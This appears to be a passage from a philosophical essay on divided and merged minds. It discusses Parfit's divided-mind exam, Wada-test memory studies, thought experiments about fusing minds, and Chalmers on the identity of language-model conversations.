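If both twins can move Krista's right arm, they could send it conflicting commands, and in principle the arm could then lock, as Raid's would under an OR gate. The published accounts don't describe this happening. Their mother says of moving each other's limbs that "they can choose when they want to do it", which suggests that doing so takes a deliberate decision and that they can refrain.

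They have had a bigger version of the problem since they learned to walk, because neither can go anywhere without the other. Their family used to remind them that they had to compromise, and their mother thought they had a private way of deciding whose turn it was to choose. Sometimes they still disagreed. In the restaurant, Tatiana crawled under the table to get away from the chicken, and Krista tried to pull her back up. They rarely fought, but when they did, each would scratch her sister and put a hand to her own cheek to soothe the pain.

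Cochrane leaves open who owns a limb that both twins can move. Krista and Tatiana could be asked, since each can speak and can object when the other does something she doesn't like. Nobody can ask Raid's two brains, or Dennett's passenger, who can't speak while someone else controls his mouth.

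## Dividing a mind briefly and rejoining it

Split-brain surgery is permanent, and Krista and Tatiana have never had separate brains. Derek Parfit imagined a man who could divide his mind for a few minutes and then rejoin it. The man is taking a maths exam in Parfit's 1971 paper and a physics exam in the fuller version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). That version also appears in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an abridged reprint of part of the book.

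### The physics exam

Parfit imagines that his two hemispheres have the same abilities, including speech and mathematics, as may be true of a few people. He also imagines a device, controlled by his eyebrows, that can block signals between the hemispheres. He can raise an eyebrow to divide his mind, and either half can then lower an eyebrow to reunite it.

With fifteen minutes left, he sees two ways to tackle the last question but can't tell which is more likely to work. If each takes ten minutes, he can't try both in turn. He decides that his right hand will do the longer calculation and his left hand the other, then raises an eyebrow to divide his mind. Ten minutes later he reunites his mind and writes out the better answer.

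He doesn't feel the division happen in either stream. In each, his experience seems to continue smoothly from before, and he remembers deciding which hand would do what. The only changes are that he loses half his visual field and can no longer feel or control one arm. In the stream that controls his right hand, he thinks about the longer calculation, feels cramp in that hand and hears his neighbour's squeaking pen. He can see his left hand writing, so he knows that he is also doing the other calculation, but he isn't aware of doing it. He has to look to find out how it is going, just as he would to find out how his neighbour is getting on.

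Looking at the other hand's work would be more awkward than Parfit suggests, because the eyes move together. To see the left-hand page in its half of the visual field, the right-handed stream would have to turn both eyes to the left of that page. The left-handed stream would then lose sight of its own work until the eyes moved back.

In each stream, he should expect that when the ten minutes are up, he will suddenly seem to remember working on two calculations during that time, and being unaware, during each, of working on the other. Parfit thinks that we can imagine this, and that the memories would be correct.

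### Why both streams were his

Each of the man's hands has visibly written a calculation, and he later remembers both trains of thought. Parfit finds it very implausible that the man did either calculation unconsciously. So there were two streams of consciousness, and someone might say that each belonged to a different person.

If each stream were a new person, the exam room would have held three people, two of whom lived for ten minutes. Those two would have memories that fitted Parfit's past, and each would wrongly believe that he was Parfit. Afterwards, Parfit would wrongly believe that he had had their thoughts. It is no easier to believe that he did one calculation and a stranger did the other. In each stream he might suspect that someone else was responsible for the other page. But once reunited he would remember both suspicions and have no reason to trust one more than the other. After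 a few more divisions he would stop having them. Parfit concludes that someone's mental life can be more like a river than a canal, because it can split into separate streams for part of its course.

Parfit uses this conclusion against a common explanation of why someone's present experiences belong together, which is that the same person is having them all. In the exam, the cramp in his right hand and his thoughts about the left-hand calculation are both his and occur at the same time, but he doesn't experience them together. So the fact that they are his can't explain why the cramp goes with one calculation and not the other. Someone could reply that each stream has its own subject, which isn't a person, but Parfit doubts that such subjects exist. He thinks it is simply a fact that one state of awareness can include several experiences, and that no owner is needed to explain it.

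His doubt is less of a problem for someone who thinks each subject is a working hemisphere, since hemispheres certainly exist. Schechter's account of split-brain patients, on which one person has two minds, would fit the exam well.

Parfit also argues that the division must be possible because it has already happened to split-brain patients, but researchers still disagree about whether these patients have two streams of consciousness. Their disagreement doesn't affect the story's main purpose, which is to test whether the idea of one person with two streams makes sense.

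### From the exam to two bodies

In the book, Parfit moves from the exam to his own version of the case of A, B and C, in which he is one of identical triplets and each half of his brain goes into a different brother's body. Because he has accepted that one person can have a divided mind, he has to take seriously the idea that he survives as a single person with two bodies.

Parfit admits that we could coherently call the two men who result from a division one person with a divided mind, but he thinks this distorts our idea of a person too much. The two men could live at opposite ends of the Earth, change in different ways and fail to recognise each other years later. If they played tennis, we would have to say that one person was playing against himself, though each half of his mind believed his opponent was someone else. Parfit also considers whether the two men together make up a third,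 as the Pope's three crowns together make one crown. But if they fought a duel and one died, we wouldn't know whether to call it murder, suicide or both.

This leaves the possibilities that he is one of the two men, the other, or neither. The halves of his brain are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one man rather than the other, unless he is something like a soul that happens to go one way. Parfit sees no evidence for such souls, and concludes that the three possibilities are descriptions of a single outcome. Similarly, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone who knew every detail could still have asked whether the old party had ceased to exist or had become one of the new ones. Depending on the details, this could be an empty question, because no further fact would answer it. If we must choose a description of fission, Parfit thinks the best one is that neither man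 is him.

The claim that identity is not what matters then follows in a few steps:

1. If surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other, he would survive, and his relation to the man who woke up would contain everything that matters in survival.
2. If they transplant both halves, his relation to each man is exactly the same as in step 1.
3. So his relation to each man still contains everything that matters.
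4. But he is neither of them.
5. So identity is not what matters.

Parfit compares someone who regards fission as death to a man who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and thinks taking it would kill him. The only difference is that in fission the extra years run side by side.

An animalist will stop at step 1, because on that view a person doesn't go with his brain. Someone who accepts step 1 will find the argument hard to resist, but they might say that part of what they value in survival is being the only one who continues their life, and that their relation to either man doesn't include the fact that a second man exists. Parfit allows that a second man would bring real drawbacks. Both men would want to write the same book and would love the same woman, who couldn't give either of them her undivided attention. There would also be benefits, since one man could become a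 novelist and the other a philosopher. Parfit thinks the drawbacks couldn't make fission nearly as bad as death.

Fission would be less useful to someone torn between a duty and a temptation. He might intend one of the two resulting men to do the duty, but that man would feel the same temptation and ask why he should be the one to resist it. The exam candidate may have the same trouble on a small scale. If one of the calculations is dull, both streams will want to do the other one.

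### One candidate and two travellers

Parfit counts one person in the exam and two after fission because the exam candidate soon reunites his mind and has only one body. In 1971 he wrote that after fission it would become "intolerable to deny" that the two were different people.

Weaver and Turri challenge this in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* by asking people who aren't philosophers about stories. In one, Derek uses a teletransporter, a machine that records the state of every cell in his body and sends the information to another planet, where a second machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. He steps in on Earth and asks to visit both his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A man steps out on each planet and gets a hug. In another story, doctors duplicate all of Derek's memories and traits in both halves of his brain, "just like two hard drives kept in perfect sync",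 and then put the halves into two new bodies.

| Story | Readers | Said that Derek did both things | Put Derek in both places | The two men become one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs on Venus and Mars | 50 | 70% | 56% | No |
| Half a brain in each of two bodies | 51 | 73% | 51% | No |
| Fetching clothes or children from two planets | 101 | 78% | 81% | Yes |
| The same, after a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% | Yes |
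| The same, after the men gain or lose weight | 100 | 77% | 88% | Yes |
| A short version with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% | Yes |

Weaver and Turri conclude that our ordinary idea of a person allows someone to be in two places at once, and that Parfit should have judged the travellers the same way he judged the exam. Readers gave about the same answers whether the men were apart for a second or a week.

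In four of the six stories, however, the two men step back into the teletransporter and one man steps out on Earth with the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other. When one has gained five pounds and the other has lost five, the man on Earth weighs what Derek did at the start. These stories include the reunion that Parfit thought important, so they can't show that reunion doesn't matter. In the two stories without a reunion, only about half the readers said Derek was in both places. The comparison is rough, because those readers were asked where he was at the end, while the others were asked whether he was in each place at any point. The story with half a brain in each body is the closest to Parfit's fission. Its readers averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 6 when asked whether both women were hugging the same person, and the difference from the midpoint could be due to chance.

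The readers' answer can be consistent with the logic of identity. If Derek is one person with two bodies, he can weigh 205 pounds on Venus and 195 on Mars, much as someone can have a warm hand and a cold foot. The answers don't settle what is true of Derek, but they count against Parfit's claim that it would be intolerable to say there is only one of him, and they make it fair to ask what justifies Parfit's different verdicts.

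The length of the division, here ten minutes, can't matter by itself. Suppose the device jams after five minutes and never reconnects the hemispheres. Until then, everything has happened just as it would have with a working device. If both streams were his at minute three, it is hard to see how a fault at minute five could make one of them someone else's. Bernard Williams similarly argued that whether a later person is you should depend only on the relation between you and that person, not on what happens elsewhere. Time matters indirectly, because it lets the streams grow apart. After ten minutes they differ by a page of physics, and after ten years they might have different friends.

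**The intention to rejoin** is already present at minute three, unlike the reunion itself, because both streams remember the plan. But the travellers who fetch the clothes also plan to come back, so the intention doesn't distinguish them from the candidate. He doesn't seem to need the plan either. If he divided his mind by accidentally raising an eyebrow, nobody would say that a new person had come into existence. And two strangers who plan to fuse are still two people until they do.

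Sharing one body is the best reason to treat the cases differently. The candidate's streams share his eyes, his heartbeat and his seat in the exam room, and the examiner will give him one mark. But sharing a body isn't enough to make two streams one person, as Dennett's narrator and his silent passenger show. It may not be necessary either. Suppose Vera's left hemisphere is in Lyon and her right hemisphere in Rome, and each now runs its own body. She switches off the radio between them for ten minutes, while one body buys bread and the other posts a letter. When she switches it on again, she remembers both errands. If we count one person in the exam, the second body doesn't seem to be a good reason to count two here.

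That makes Weaver and Turri's readers right about short trips from which both travellers return, and Parfit right about the tennis players. Between these cases, the two streams of consciousness differ more and more and become harder to rejoin, and there is no obvious place to draw a line. Parfit can accept this because he thinks "one person with a divided mind" and "two people sharing a body" also describe one outcome, but it is more of a problem for someone who believes there is always a definite number of people.

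### Putting half a brain to sleep

All of this assumes that when the link comes back, the man remembers what both halves did. The Wada test, a medical procedure, gives some evidence about whether he would. According to Loring and Meador, Juhn Wada developed it in the late 1940s to find out which hemisphere controls a patient's speech, and it became routine before epilepsy surgery in the mid-1950s. Brain scans and recordings have since replaced much of it.

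A doctor passes a thin tube up to the artery that feeds one side of the brain and injects a short-acting anaesthetic. Doctors used amobarbital for decades, and the hospital in *Selective correlation of hippocampal volumes with WADA memory scores* (2025) uses propofol or etomidate. The arm on the opposite side goes limp. *Carotid Sodium Amobarbital Injection* says that patients also stop responding to the opposite half of the visual field. If the drug has reached the speaking hemisphere, they usually can't talk for 4 to 10 minutes. The other hemisphere can still see and feel things. In the version of the test described in *Comparison of Language and Memory Lateralization by Functional MRI and Wada Test*, patients see eight items about 160 seconds after the injection, and doctors test their memory of them at ten minutes.

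This matches Parfit's physics exam only in part, because one stream of consciousness continues while the other stops. But the link between the hemispheres returns, and doctors can then ask the patient what he remembers from the minutes when only one hemisphere was awake.

In 1978 Gail Risse and Michael Gazzaniga published "Well-kept secrets of the right hemisphere", a study of patients whose speaking left hemisphere was briefly put to sleep with a drug. While it slept, they put an object in the patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere feels. Once speech had returned, patients couldn't name the object, but they could point to it among a set of objects. The right hemisphere had formed a memory on its own, and patients couldn't put it into words even after the two hemispheres were reconnected. Parfit's candidate expects to remember both calculations at once, but on this evidence he might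 have no idea what his right hemisphere had been doing until something reminded him.

Perrine, Donofrio and colleagues (1998), in *Interhemispheric memory transfer in the intracarotid amobarbital procedure*, concluded instead that what one hemisphere sees is available to the other after the drug clears. They showed 32 patients words, pictures and items that could be remembered as either, and later tested recognition by speech and by pointing. The kind of item did not affect which way of answering worked. Patients did worse only when the drug had been in the hemisphere opposite the one where their seizures started, so the damaged hemisphere had to do the remembering.

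The two results may be compatible, because Risse and Gazzaniga's patients failed when they had to come up with a name unaided, while Perrine and colleagues tested recognition, which is easier. Recall and recognition also differed when Kaplan, Meadows and colleagues (1994) showed patients four objects while one hemisphere was asleep. Patients were better at recalling the objects in words if the left hemisphere had seen them and wasn't the source of the seizures, and better at recognising them if the right hemisphere had seen them. The hemispheres also differ in what they store well. *Wada testing reveals frontal lateralization for the memorization of words and faces* reports that patients remembered faces better than words if their left hemisphere had been asleep.

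Patients often recall nothing without help. Raghavan, Barr and Nelson (2001), in *The Clinical Utility of Failures of Spontaneous Recall*, note that many have no memory of being shown the items. The drug may be partly responsible, since it can make patients drowsy. Their epilepsy may also contribute, since it often damages the brain areas that form new memories, so people with healthy brains might remember more.

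Someone who has forgotten the whole test is still the person who took it, so Parfit's argument may depend less on the memories than it appears to. Even if the candidate remembered only the right-handed calculation, it would be more natural to say that he had done the other one and forgotten it than that someone else had done it.

Each hemisphere might also give its own version of the patient's past. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* reports that doctors noticed by chance that patients' emotional memories of an event changed while the right hemisphere was anesthetized. The paper traces a theory of how the hemispheres divide up emotion to this observation, and says a proper test should choose two kinds of event beforehand. If the effect is real, a person with a divided mind could disagree with himself about how frightening an event had been,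 and would have to settle the disagreement when he reunited his mind.

### Did the memory cross over?

None of these tests shows where the memory is once the patient has recovered. When he points to the right object, the hemisphere that felt it is awake and could be the one recognising it. The memory may have stayed in that hemisphere and become accessible to the rest of the brain, or the other hemisphere may have acquired a copy. To find out, someone would have to put the hemisphere that formed the memory to sleep and test the other one.

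In experiments reported in 1960, Jan Bureš and Olga Burešová temporarily silenced one side of the cortex in rats. They put potassium chloride on its surface, which sets off waves of spreading depression that leave the cells on that side almost silent for hours. The rat then learned a simple task with the other side. The next day they silenced the trained side instead. Both sides had been active overnight, but the rat behaved as if it had never learned the task. If they let it practise a few times with both sides active before silencing the trained side, the other side could do the task too.

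In 1961 Russell and Ochs reported that a single trial with both sides of the brain awake could be enough to copy a memory from one side to the other. So in rats, restoring the link between the sides didn't copy the memory by itself, but using the memory while the link was open apparently did.

In 1967 Allen Schneider proposed another explanation, in which the memory was never confined to one side. Silencing one side of a rat's cortex makes the rat feel different, and animals often fail to do what they have learned when they are in a different state. On his account, the rat failed because it had learned the task in one state and was tested in another, and practising with both sides awake taught it to perform the task in more than one state. This would also explain why one trial was enough, and it makes the rat experiments weaker evidence about where memories are than they first seemed.

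The Wada test could provide better evidence of whether memories formed in one hemisphere are copied to the other. Some hospitals anaesthetise each hemisphere in turn on the same day. Doctors could anaesthetise the left hemisphere, show pictures to the right, wait for the patient to recover, and then ask about the pictures while the right hemisphere was anaesthetised. If the left hemisphere could describe them, it would have its own copy of the memory.

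The evidence so far suggests that once both hemispheres are awake, a person can usually recognise what one of them learned alone, but may not be able to recall it unaided, especially if it was never put into words. Parfit's candidate should do better than Risse and Gazzaniga's patients, because both his hemispheres can speak and both have been doing physics. He will also have two sheets of working to jog his memory. But he has to combine two trains of thought that ran at the same time, whereas a Wada patient only has to remember one.

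## Merging two minds that have lived apart

Parfit's exam candidate reunites his mind after ten minutes, but the two men at the end of Dennett's story have had separate thoughts for two weeks. Neither man suggests that they become one again. If the engineers could merge them, nobody would need the second body or the coin toss.

Neither man knows which brain is his. To keep the roles clear, this section assumes that the narrator, who controlled the body during those two weeks, has Yorick, the living brain, and that the passenger runs on Hubert, the computer. It also assumes that Hubert has a mind, because otherwise there would be no second mind to merge.

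### A fortnight remembered twice

If each man was awake for 16 hours a day, each had 224 hours of experience in 14 days. Someone with both sets of memories would have 448 hours of memory from 224 hours of events. (The passenger may have more, since he complains that the narrator's tossing kept him awake. Three extra hours a night would add another 42.)

The exam candidate remembers two different calculations, whereas the merged man would remember one dinner with his wife, seen through one pair of eyes, with two trains of thought. In one, he tells her he wants to spend the summer by the sea, and means it. In the other, he hears his own voice say this and wishes he could tell her he would rather go to the mountains.

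People who change their minds remember having one opinion and then the other, but the merged man's two opinions date from the same time, and neither led to the other. He might also mistake the two memories for memories of two dinners and think that he had already told his wife about the sea.

He would also remember being both the prisoner and the oblivious jailer.

### Overwriting one with the other

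The quickest procedure is to record Yorick's present state, stop Hubert, load the recording into Hubert and restart it. Houston did something similar when it built Hubert. Copying Hubert's state into Yorick would be much harder, because the engineers would have to change the connections between neurons all over a living brain.

Overwriting destroys the passenger's 224 hours, roughly a thousandth of the narrator's waking life if he is 36, as Dennett was in 1978. In *Coalescing Minds*, a paper about joining brains, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine minds that regard deleting one copy as no different from a brief amnesia. The narrator might have agreed before the two brains diverged. The passenger has more reason to object, because he would lose every thought he has had as a separate man.

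If a person lasts as long as his psychological continuity does, the passenger doesn't survive. He and the man who wakes up share a childhood, but nothing the passenger thought during the fortnight influences that man. The only chain of psychological connections between them goes back to their common past and then forward again, and Parfit requires the chain to run in one direction in time.

Someone who holds a brain-based view and counts Hubert as a brain could say that the passenger survives. According to Parfit, Bernard Williams argued that you would survive as long as your brain remained the brain of a living person, even if none of your psychology did. On this view, the passenger would wake up thinking that he had spent two weeks giving lectures.

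Overwriting also leaves two brains running one body. They are in step again, as they were before the drift, and could drift apart again.

### Importing one man's memories

The engineers could instead compare Hubert's present state with a record from before the drift, find what changed during the fortnight, and write the new memories into Yorick. The narrator would then remember being the passenger. But Hubert would still be running, so there would still be two men. To finish the merger, the engineers would have to switch Hubert off or overwrite it with Yorick's updated state.

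The narrator survives receiving the passenger's memories on any theory, just as he would survive reading a vivid diary. Whether the passenger survives depends on how much of him the memories preserve. If the engineers copy only the memories, the narrator will know about the passenger's fortnight, but the resolutions the passenger made during it will be lost.

It may be impossible to copy only the memories. In Greg Egan's story *Closer* (1992), a couple about to share their memories wonder whether "memory" and "personality" are really separate, since a neural network doesn't store data in one place and its program in another. A memory of two weeks of terror probably includes a tendency to panic in small spaces. If the engineers copy that tendency, the narrator becomes a little like the passenger, but if they leave it out, he has something closer to a report of the terror than a memory of it.

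### Linking both until they work as one

The slowest procedure keeps both brains running and adds connections between them until they work as one. Sotala and Valpola compare this to a split-brain operation in reverse. Based on the size of the corpus callosum, they guess that joining two brains would take at least millions of connections. Their best example of a thought-controlled robotic hand used 96 electrodes, and even a million connections would be about ten thousand times as many. The split-brain patient BT needed only a centimetre of corpus callosum, which suggests that a fraction of its fibres may be enough, though BT's hemispheres had developed together.

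Brain-to-brain links so far carry very little information. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a block. A third person, who couldn't see the screen, received their decisions as magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain.

Sotala and Valpola expect a single mind because of a theory of attention called biased competition. An area of the cortex often receives input that fits several interpretations. Signals from other areas support one interpretation or another, and the one with the most support wins, so areas all over the cortex tend to settle on the same object. If two brains had enough connections for each to influence which interpretation wins in the other, they would settle on the same object too. A cortical area has to learn what signals from its neighbours mean,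 so Sotala and Valpola think a brain would need days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension.

Yorick and Hubert could merge faster than two strangers. Hubert is a copy, so every neuron in Yorick has a simulated counterpart that does the same job, and a signal between them would mean the same thing at both ends. But because they are so alike, they would also gain less. An economist who joined brains with a physicist might notice connections between their subjects that neither could see alone, which is one of Sotala and Valpola's reasons for wanting to merge minds. Yorick and Hubert would gain only each other's memories of the fortnight they spent apart.

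The table shows what happens to the passenger. In the first two procedures the narrator survives, and in the third he is in the same position as the passenger.

| Theory | Overwriting Hubert | Importing his memories, then switching Hubert off | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | Survives with the wrong memories | Dies | Keeps his brain, now part of a larger one |
| Functionalist, with psychological continuity | Doesn't survive | Survives to the extent that his traits do | Continues in the merged man |
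| Content-based | His story stops | His story becomes an episode in the narrator's | The two stories become one |
| Animalist | One man throughout | One man throughout | One man throughout |

Sotala and Valpola give the example of Albert and Bob, who merge into "Albob". Some psychological theories say that both men continue in Albob. This is a weaker claim than saying that both are Albob, since two different men can't both be identical to one. Other psychological theories don't allow two people to continue in one, and say that Albert and Bob no longer exist and Albob is a new person.

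David Lewis's view has the odder result that there are two people here, because there are two continuous series of stages, which differ only during the fortnight. The two would share a childhood and an old age. On Wiley's view, identity runs only backwards, so the merged man can say that he was both men.

### What he can keep and what he has to settle

Some disagreements can remain after the merger. The merged man can remember wanting the sea and wanting the mountains, because both memories are accurate. He can also remember both enjoying and hating the same lecture.

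Beliefs about the present are different because they can contradict each other. Suppose a colleague told a story about missing money, and one man decided she was lying while the other believed her. The merged man can't hold both beliefs. Even agreement is a problem, because both men heard the same words through the same ears. Suppose each began by thinking she was as likely to be lying as not, and the way she told the story was three times as likely if she was lying as if she was telling the truth. Each would then be 75 per cent sure that she was lying. If the merged man treats himself as two witnesses, he multiplies the odds of three to one by three again and becomes 90 per cent sure, although he has no more evidence than before.

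Conflicting plans also have to be settled. Suppose the dean asked him to run the department next year. The narrator accepted, and the passenger, hearing himself accept, decided to refuse. The merged man can remember both decisions, but in September he will either do the job or not. A handout on fusion from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) makes the same point with the example of a person who can't intend both to go shopping and not to.

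Parfit suggests a rule for two strangers who fuse. Compatible traits both survive, so if one person loves Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other loves Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the resulting person will have both tastes and both plans. Opposed traits cancel out if they are equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger one survives in a weaker form. Parfit, who hates red hair and always votes Labour, imagines fusing with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person is a floating voter who doesn't care about red hair.

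The rule works badly for the dean. If the two intentions cancel out, the merged man has no plan for September, but the dean still has the man's promise. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind would have to keep contracts that only one of the original minds had made. Here it seems easier to say yes, because the dean dealt with one man who had one voice, and nobody could have told him about the objection.

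Loyalties are harder to handle, because they have strengths and the two men began with the same ones. Software engineers face a similar problem when two people have edited copies of one file. They compare both copies with the last version the two had in common and keep each person's changes. Sotala and Valpola propose something like this for several streams of thought that share a memory, which is to combine the changes that each stream makes to the connections between neurons. With made-up strengths from 0 to 10, the two methods give different results:

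| | Before the drift | Narrator | Passenger | Average | Adding both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being trapped | 2 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Liking for a colleague | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Grief for a friend whose death both heard about | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Averaging the two minds halves whatever only one man learned, so the merged man remembers the passenger's ordeal as less frightening than it was. Adding both men's changes to the version they last shared preserves the fear but doubles the grief, because both men grieved over the same death. To avoid this, the engineers would have to know which changes had the same cause, and two brains with the same senses would have many such changes. Strangers who fuse have no earlier version in common, so Parfit's rule can only weigh one person's traits against the other's.

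The passenger's anger at the narrator is a different kind of problem. The merged man might forgive himself at once, since he remembers that the narrator knew nothing. Or he might stay angry with the narrator, who no longer exists as a separate person and whose body is now his own.

### Death, marriage or a change of mind

Parfit thinks it less absurd to call fusion death than to call division death, because the person who wakes up isn't entirely like either of the originals. But he compares fusion to treatments that change people's characteristics, which many people welcome and "only the very self-satisfied" would think of as death. He also compares it to marriage. Someone about to fuse has as much control over what the resulting person will do as someone about to marry has over what the couple will do, and can choose a partner just as carefully, perhaps after a "trial fusion". He concludes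 that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so survival must come in degrees.

Comparing fusion to medical treatment or marriage does not work very well. Patients usually choose treatments that remove traits they dislike, but a committed Labour voter who becomes a floating voter through fusion has lost something he valued, whether or not he has survived. Married people can go on disagreeing, and they can divorce, but after a fusion nobody is left to argue for either side. Parfit (1987) later admitted that the case "raises many doubts" and said that was why he had given it little more than a glance.

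Parfit's general claim about degrees has better support in his Combined Spectrum. In this series of cases, scientists replace more and more of his cells, until the person who wakes up is exactly like Greta Garbo at 30. He finds it very hard to believe that one extra cell could decide whether that person was him, and concludes that in the middle of the range the question of whether it is him is empty. Fusing with a complete stranger would put both people somewhere in the middle. Yorick and Hubert agree about nearly everything, so they would stay very close to the end where little changes, and fusion would be much more like a change of mind.

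Zohny and Savulescu think that speed matters too. A rapid merger could break so many direct psychological connections that it would be a kind of death, whereas a gradual one might let both people persist. A gradual merger keeps each day's person close to the previous day's, but the last person isn't necessarily any closer to the first than after a rapid merger. If someone ends up with half his old convictions, he has lost the other half whether it took a night or ten years. A gradual merger gives people time to object, though. Merging Yorick and Hubert would break few connections at any speed.

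### Joining brains slowly

In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs (2015) describes a slow merger in which Martian scientists put electrodes in two people's brains, so that activity in one triggers activity in the other by radio. The links grow over months or years, until the brains are as closely connected as the two hemispheres of a single brain.

At first the two people have to learn to interpret each other's signals, much as people learn to talk. One might see lights whenever the other thinks hard about maths, and they have to ask each other what they are feeling. They also learn to hide things, as people learn to keep a poker face. Roelofs doesn't think they share experiences at this point, because each has her own experience, in her own brain, caused by the other's.

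Later they attend to things together, and it becomes hard to say who did what. If one is graceful and the other clumsy, the graceful one may start correcting the other's posture, and the clumsy one may let this become a habit. If one decides to picture a yellow flamingo and the other, who has a better visual imagination, supplies the image, the first will feel that she imagined it herself.

Someone in this position might try to make a decision entirely on her own. Roelofs points out that to find out what she really wants, she has to be open to all her thoughts, many of which now come from the other person. If she shuts out everything that might be the other's, she also shuts out much of herself.

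He distinguishes four possible outcomes:

- **Merging:** a single mind controls both bodies and is recognisably continuous with both people.
- **Domination:** a single mind results, but only one of the two people is recognisable in it.
- **Dissociation:** each person learns to keep the other out, and two minds remain in what is physically one brain.
- **Dissolution:** the process is so traumatic that neither mind survives it.

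The outcome depends partly on how the two people treat each other. Roelofs recommends choosing stable people who already love and trust each other. Yorick and Hubert have the same temperament and few secrets from each other, but one of them has just spent two weeks as the other's helpless prisoner and was close to a breakdown. With the switch in his hand, the former passenger might try to dominate, or either man might learn to shut the other out.

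Roelofs thinks that if the two people merge, both survive. Neither is identical to the merged person, but together they make up that person, just as two rocks can become parts of one rock. The neurons in each brain go on doing the same kinds of thing as before, so he sees no reason to think the smaller minds have disappeared. This avoids the contradiction about identity and explains why nobody needs to mourn either of them.

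Surviving only as part of someone else may give a man little comfort, because he can't make a plan that is his alone. Roelofs replies that the part still has a rich mental life, unlike the molecules of someone eaten by an animal. That is true if a subject can have other subjects as parts, but many theories of consciousness deny this. The merged man couldn't confirm by introspection that he had such parts, since each part would take the whole man's decisions for its own.

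### A trial fusion

Egan's story *Closer* describes a trial fusion of the kind Parfit had in mind. Michael and Sian are a couple in a future where nearly everyone replaces their brain at eighteen with a "jewel", a computer that has learned to imitate it. Michael longs to know what it is like to be someone else. A researcher named Bentley offers couples eight hours with identical minds.

The transition takes twenty minutes. In the first ten, the two people gain access to each other's memories. One of them thinks a message, and the other remembers having thought it and replies, until neither can tell whose turn it is. In the next ten, Bentley moves both jewels towards a compromise personality. He then puts the jewels in exactly the same state, and the two wake up in identical robot bodies in identical rooms.

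The result is close to what Parfit's rule predicts. The merged person feels like the couple's "lowest common denominator" and "less, not more, than the sum of my parts". It goes through its two sets of memories of the relationship, including all the small lies and hidden resentments that had kept the couple together, and nobody is there to explain or excuse them. It isn't afraid of ending, because it still has Michael and Sian's shared wish to be separate again.

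Michael doesn't get his answer, because the merged person can't tell whether it really knows how Michael and Sian experienced things or whether remembering translates their experiences into its own familiar terms. A person formed by merging Yorick and Hubert would have the same difficulty, though their ways of experiencing things would presumably be much alike.

Michael and Sian break up a week after Bentley separates their minds. They now understand each other so completely that being together is like being alone. Michael has also picked up Sian's belief that a lover should be a mystery, so restoring his personality hasn't removed all of hers.

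A fictional couple can't show what would happen to a real one, but the story does separate two things that people usually treat as one: merging the contents of two minds and reducing the number of machines. Bentley does only the first. There are two jewels in two bodies throughout, in step for eight hours like Raid's two brains. Someone who counts brains will say there were always two subjects, who briefly became exactly alike. A content-based theorist might say that two people became one, although the two rooms make that doubtful for anyone who thinks the contents of thoughts depend on the surroundings.

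### Merging software

Bentley can do all this because a jewel is a computer. Sotala and Valpola note that if Albert's and Bob's brains were both running as programs on the same computer, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be no different in kind from connecting two neurons within Albert's brain. Engineers could copy both programs first, try a merger and discard the failures. The law in *Closer* requires such snapshots. Restoring a snapshot does harm, though, because it overwrites whoever has come into existence since it was taken.

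Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds willing to copy and merge themselves might have an advantage over others, so that eventually most minds wouldn't care about their personal identity. The spread of this attitude wouldn't show whether a mind survives merging.

Merging is even easier to specify for conversations with language models. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people in these conversations are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. He thinks this entity is at least a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Chalmers compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home.

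Suppose someone copies a conversation with a language model halfway through and continues the two copies differently. If the speaker's identity follows the thread of memory, there are now two speakers. The user can merge them by pasting both continuations into one conversation. In the simplest case the model hasn't changed, so there is nothing like synapses to combine, and the merged conversation keeps every word. It still distorts the past a little, because the continuations ran side by side but the one pasted second will look like it happened later.

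Knowing exactly how the merge was done doesn't settle how many subjects there were. Counting threads gives two speakers and then one, while counting abstract models gives one throughout. Counting hardware may give some other number, since one machine can serve many conversations and one conversation can move between machines. Whichever way we count, the things counted may have no experiences. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these conversations and largely avoids the question of experience.

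Merging two minds' memories may not merge their streams of consciousness. Sotala and Valpola imagine an artificial extension of the brain that runs several conscious trains of thought at once, all drawing on one shared memory. If Houston built this for Yorick and Hubert, each would remember what the other had done, but they could still think about different things at the same time. Parfit would probably call them one person with a divided mind, but only one train of thought could control what Fortinbras said next.
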